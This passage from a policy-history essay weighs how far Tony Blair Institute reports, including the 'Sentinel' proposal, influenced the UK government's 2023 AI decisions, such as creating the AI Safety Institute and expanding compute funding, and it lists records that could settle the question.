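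Blair's and Hague's names may have helped, though the effect is difficult to measure. A Prime Minister who spends hundreds of millions of pounds on a new technology risks attacks from the opposition. Support from Blair, a former Labour leader, made such attacks less likely. TBI's launch panel also included Darren Jones, a Labour MP who chaired a Commons committee, according to Air Street Press. Labour support could have made Sunak's decisions easier even if the report gave him no new ideas.

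### Decisions that came after the June report

The AI Council closed 24 days after Macon-Cooney and colleagues asked ministers in their report to dissolve it. Officials had probably planned the closure before the report came out, which makes this the best example of a proposal that ministers adopted later for other reasons. The report may still have made the closure easier for ministers to defend.

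The reports' influence on the AI Safety Institute is harder to judge. Sunak announced the institute more than four months after the Sentinel proposal, so the report had time to have an effect. Several people who might have read the proposal, including Rajkumar, worked on the institute. Sentinel and the institute also had the same basic purpose of testing advanced models inside the state.

Ministers adopted the parts of Sentinel that other people also wanted and left out most of what made it distinctive, including its budget, its legal freedoms and its path to becoming a regulator. Sunak presented the institute as an extension of the taskforce, saying in *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's speech on AI* that the steps already taken had made it possible "to go even further". The taskforce had recruited a research team for a summit that was about to end. The team needed a permanent home, and ministers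 could easily have seen that without reading about Sentinel.

This argument is not decisive. A minister who liked Sentinel but could not get £1 billion from the Treasury might have created something very like AISI. The report could also have helped officials to see a permanent laboratory as the natural next step. Some such influence is plausible, but it would be wrong to call AISI Sentinel under another name.

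The extra money for computing in November is perhaps the most likely effect of the reports. Macon-Cooney and colleagues had told ministers that the spring plans were far too small, and within six months ministers had enlarged them. Rajkumar was working on the programme at the time. But Ghahramani's panel had also wanted more capacity for AI, and the taskforce needed chips for its research. Ministers fell far short of the tenfold increase in the report, so they at most moved in the direction that Blair and Hague had recommended.

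### What others concluded and which records might settle it

Journalists who explained the change in policy generally attributed it to causes other than the reports. Hayward (2023), in *Is the government's approach to AI hardening?*, wrote on the day of the June report that the government had begun briefing about a tougher line in the months after its March white paper, as scientists issued warnings and people panicked about ChatGPT. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) begins its account of AISI with the company heads' visit to Downing Street in May 2023. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* for the Institute for Government, treats the summit as the Prime Minister's own "big play".

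None of these writers set out to measure TBI's influence, so their accounts cannot rule it out. Most claims that TBI did have influence come from people connected to the report. A biographical note on Zandermann, a TBI analyst who contributed to the report, calls it "influential" but gives no example of a decision it changed. There is better evidence of Blair's access to the next prime minister, Starmer, who spoke privately with Blair, Clifford and Demis Hassabis about AI, according to the New Statesman.

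New evidence could change this assessment. Emails might show that TBI sent drafts to Number 10 before Sunak's speech. Officials' advice to ministers in the summer of 2023 might show whether they cited Sentinel as a model for the institute. Clifford, Rajkumar and Henry de Zoete, Sunak's AI adviser, could also say what they had read and whether it changed their minds. Departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, but usually describe the subject in only a few words. Most government papers from 2023 will not reach the National Archives until about 2043.
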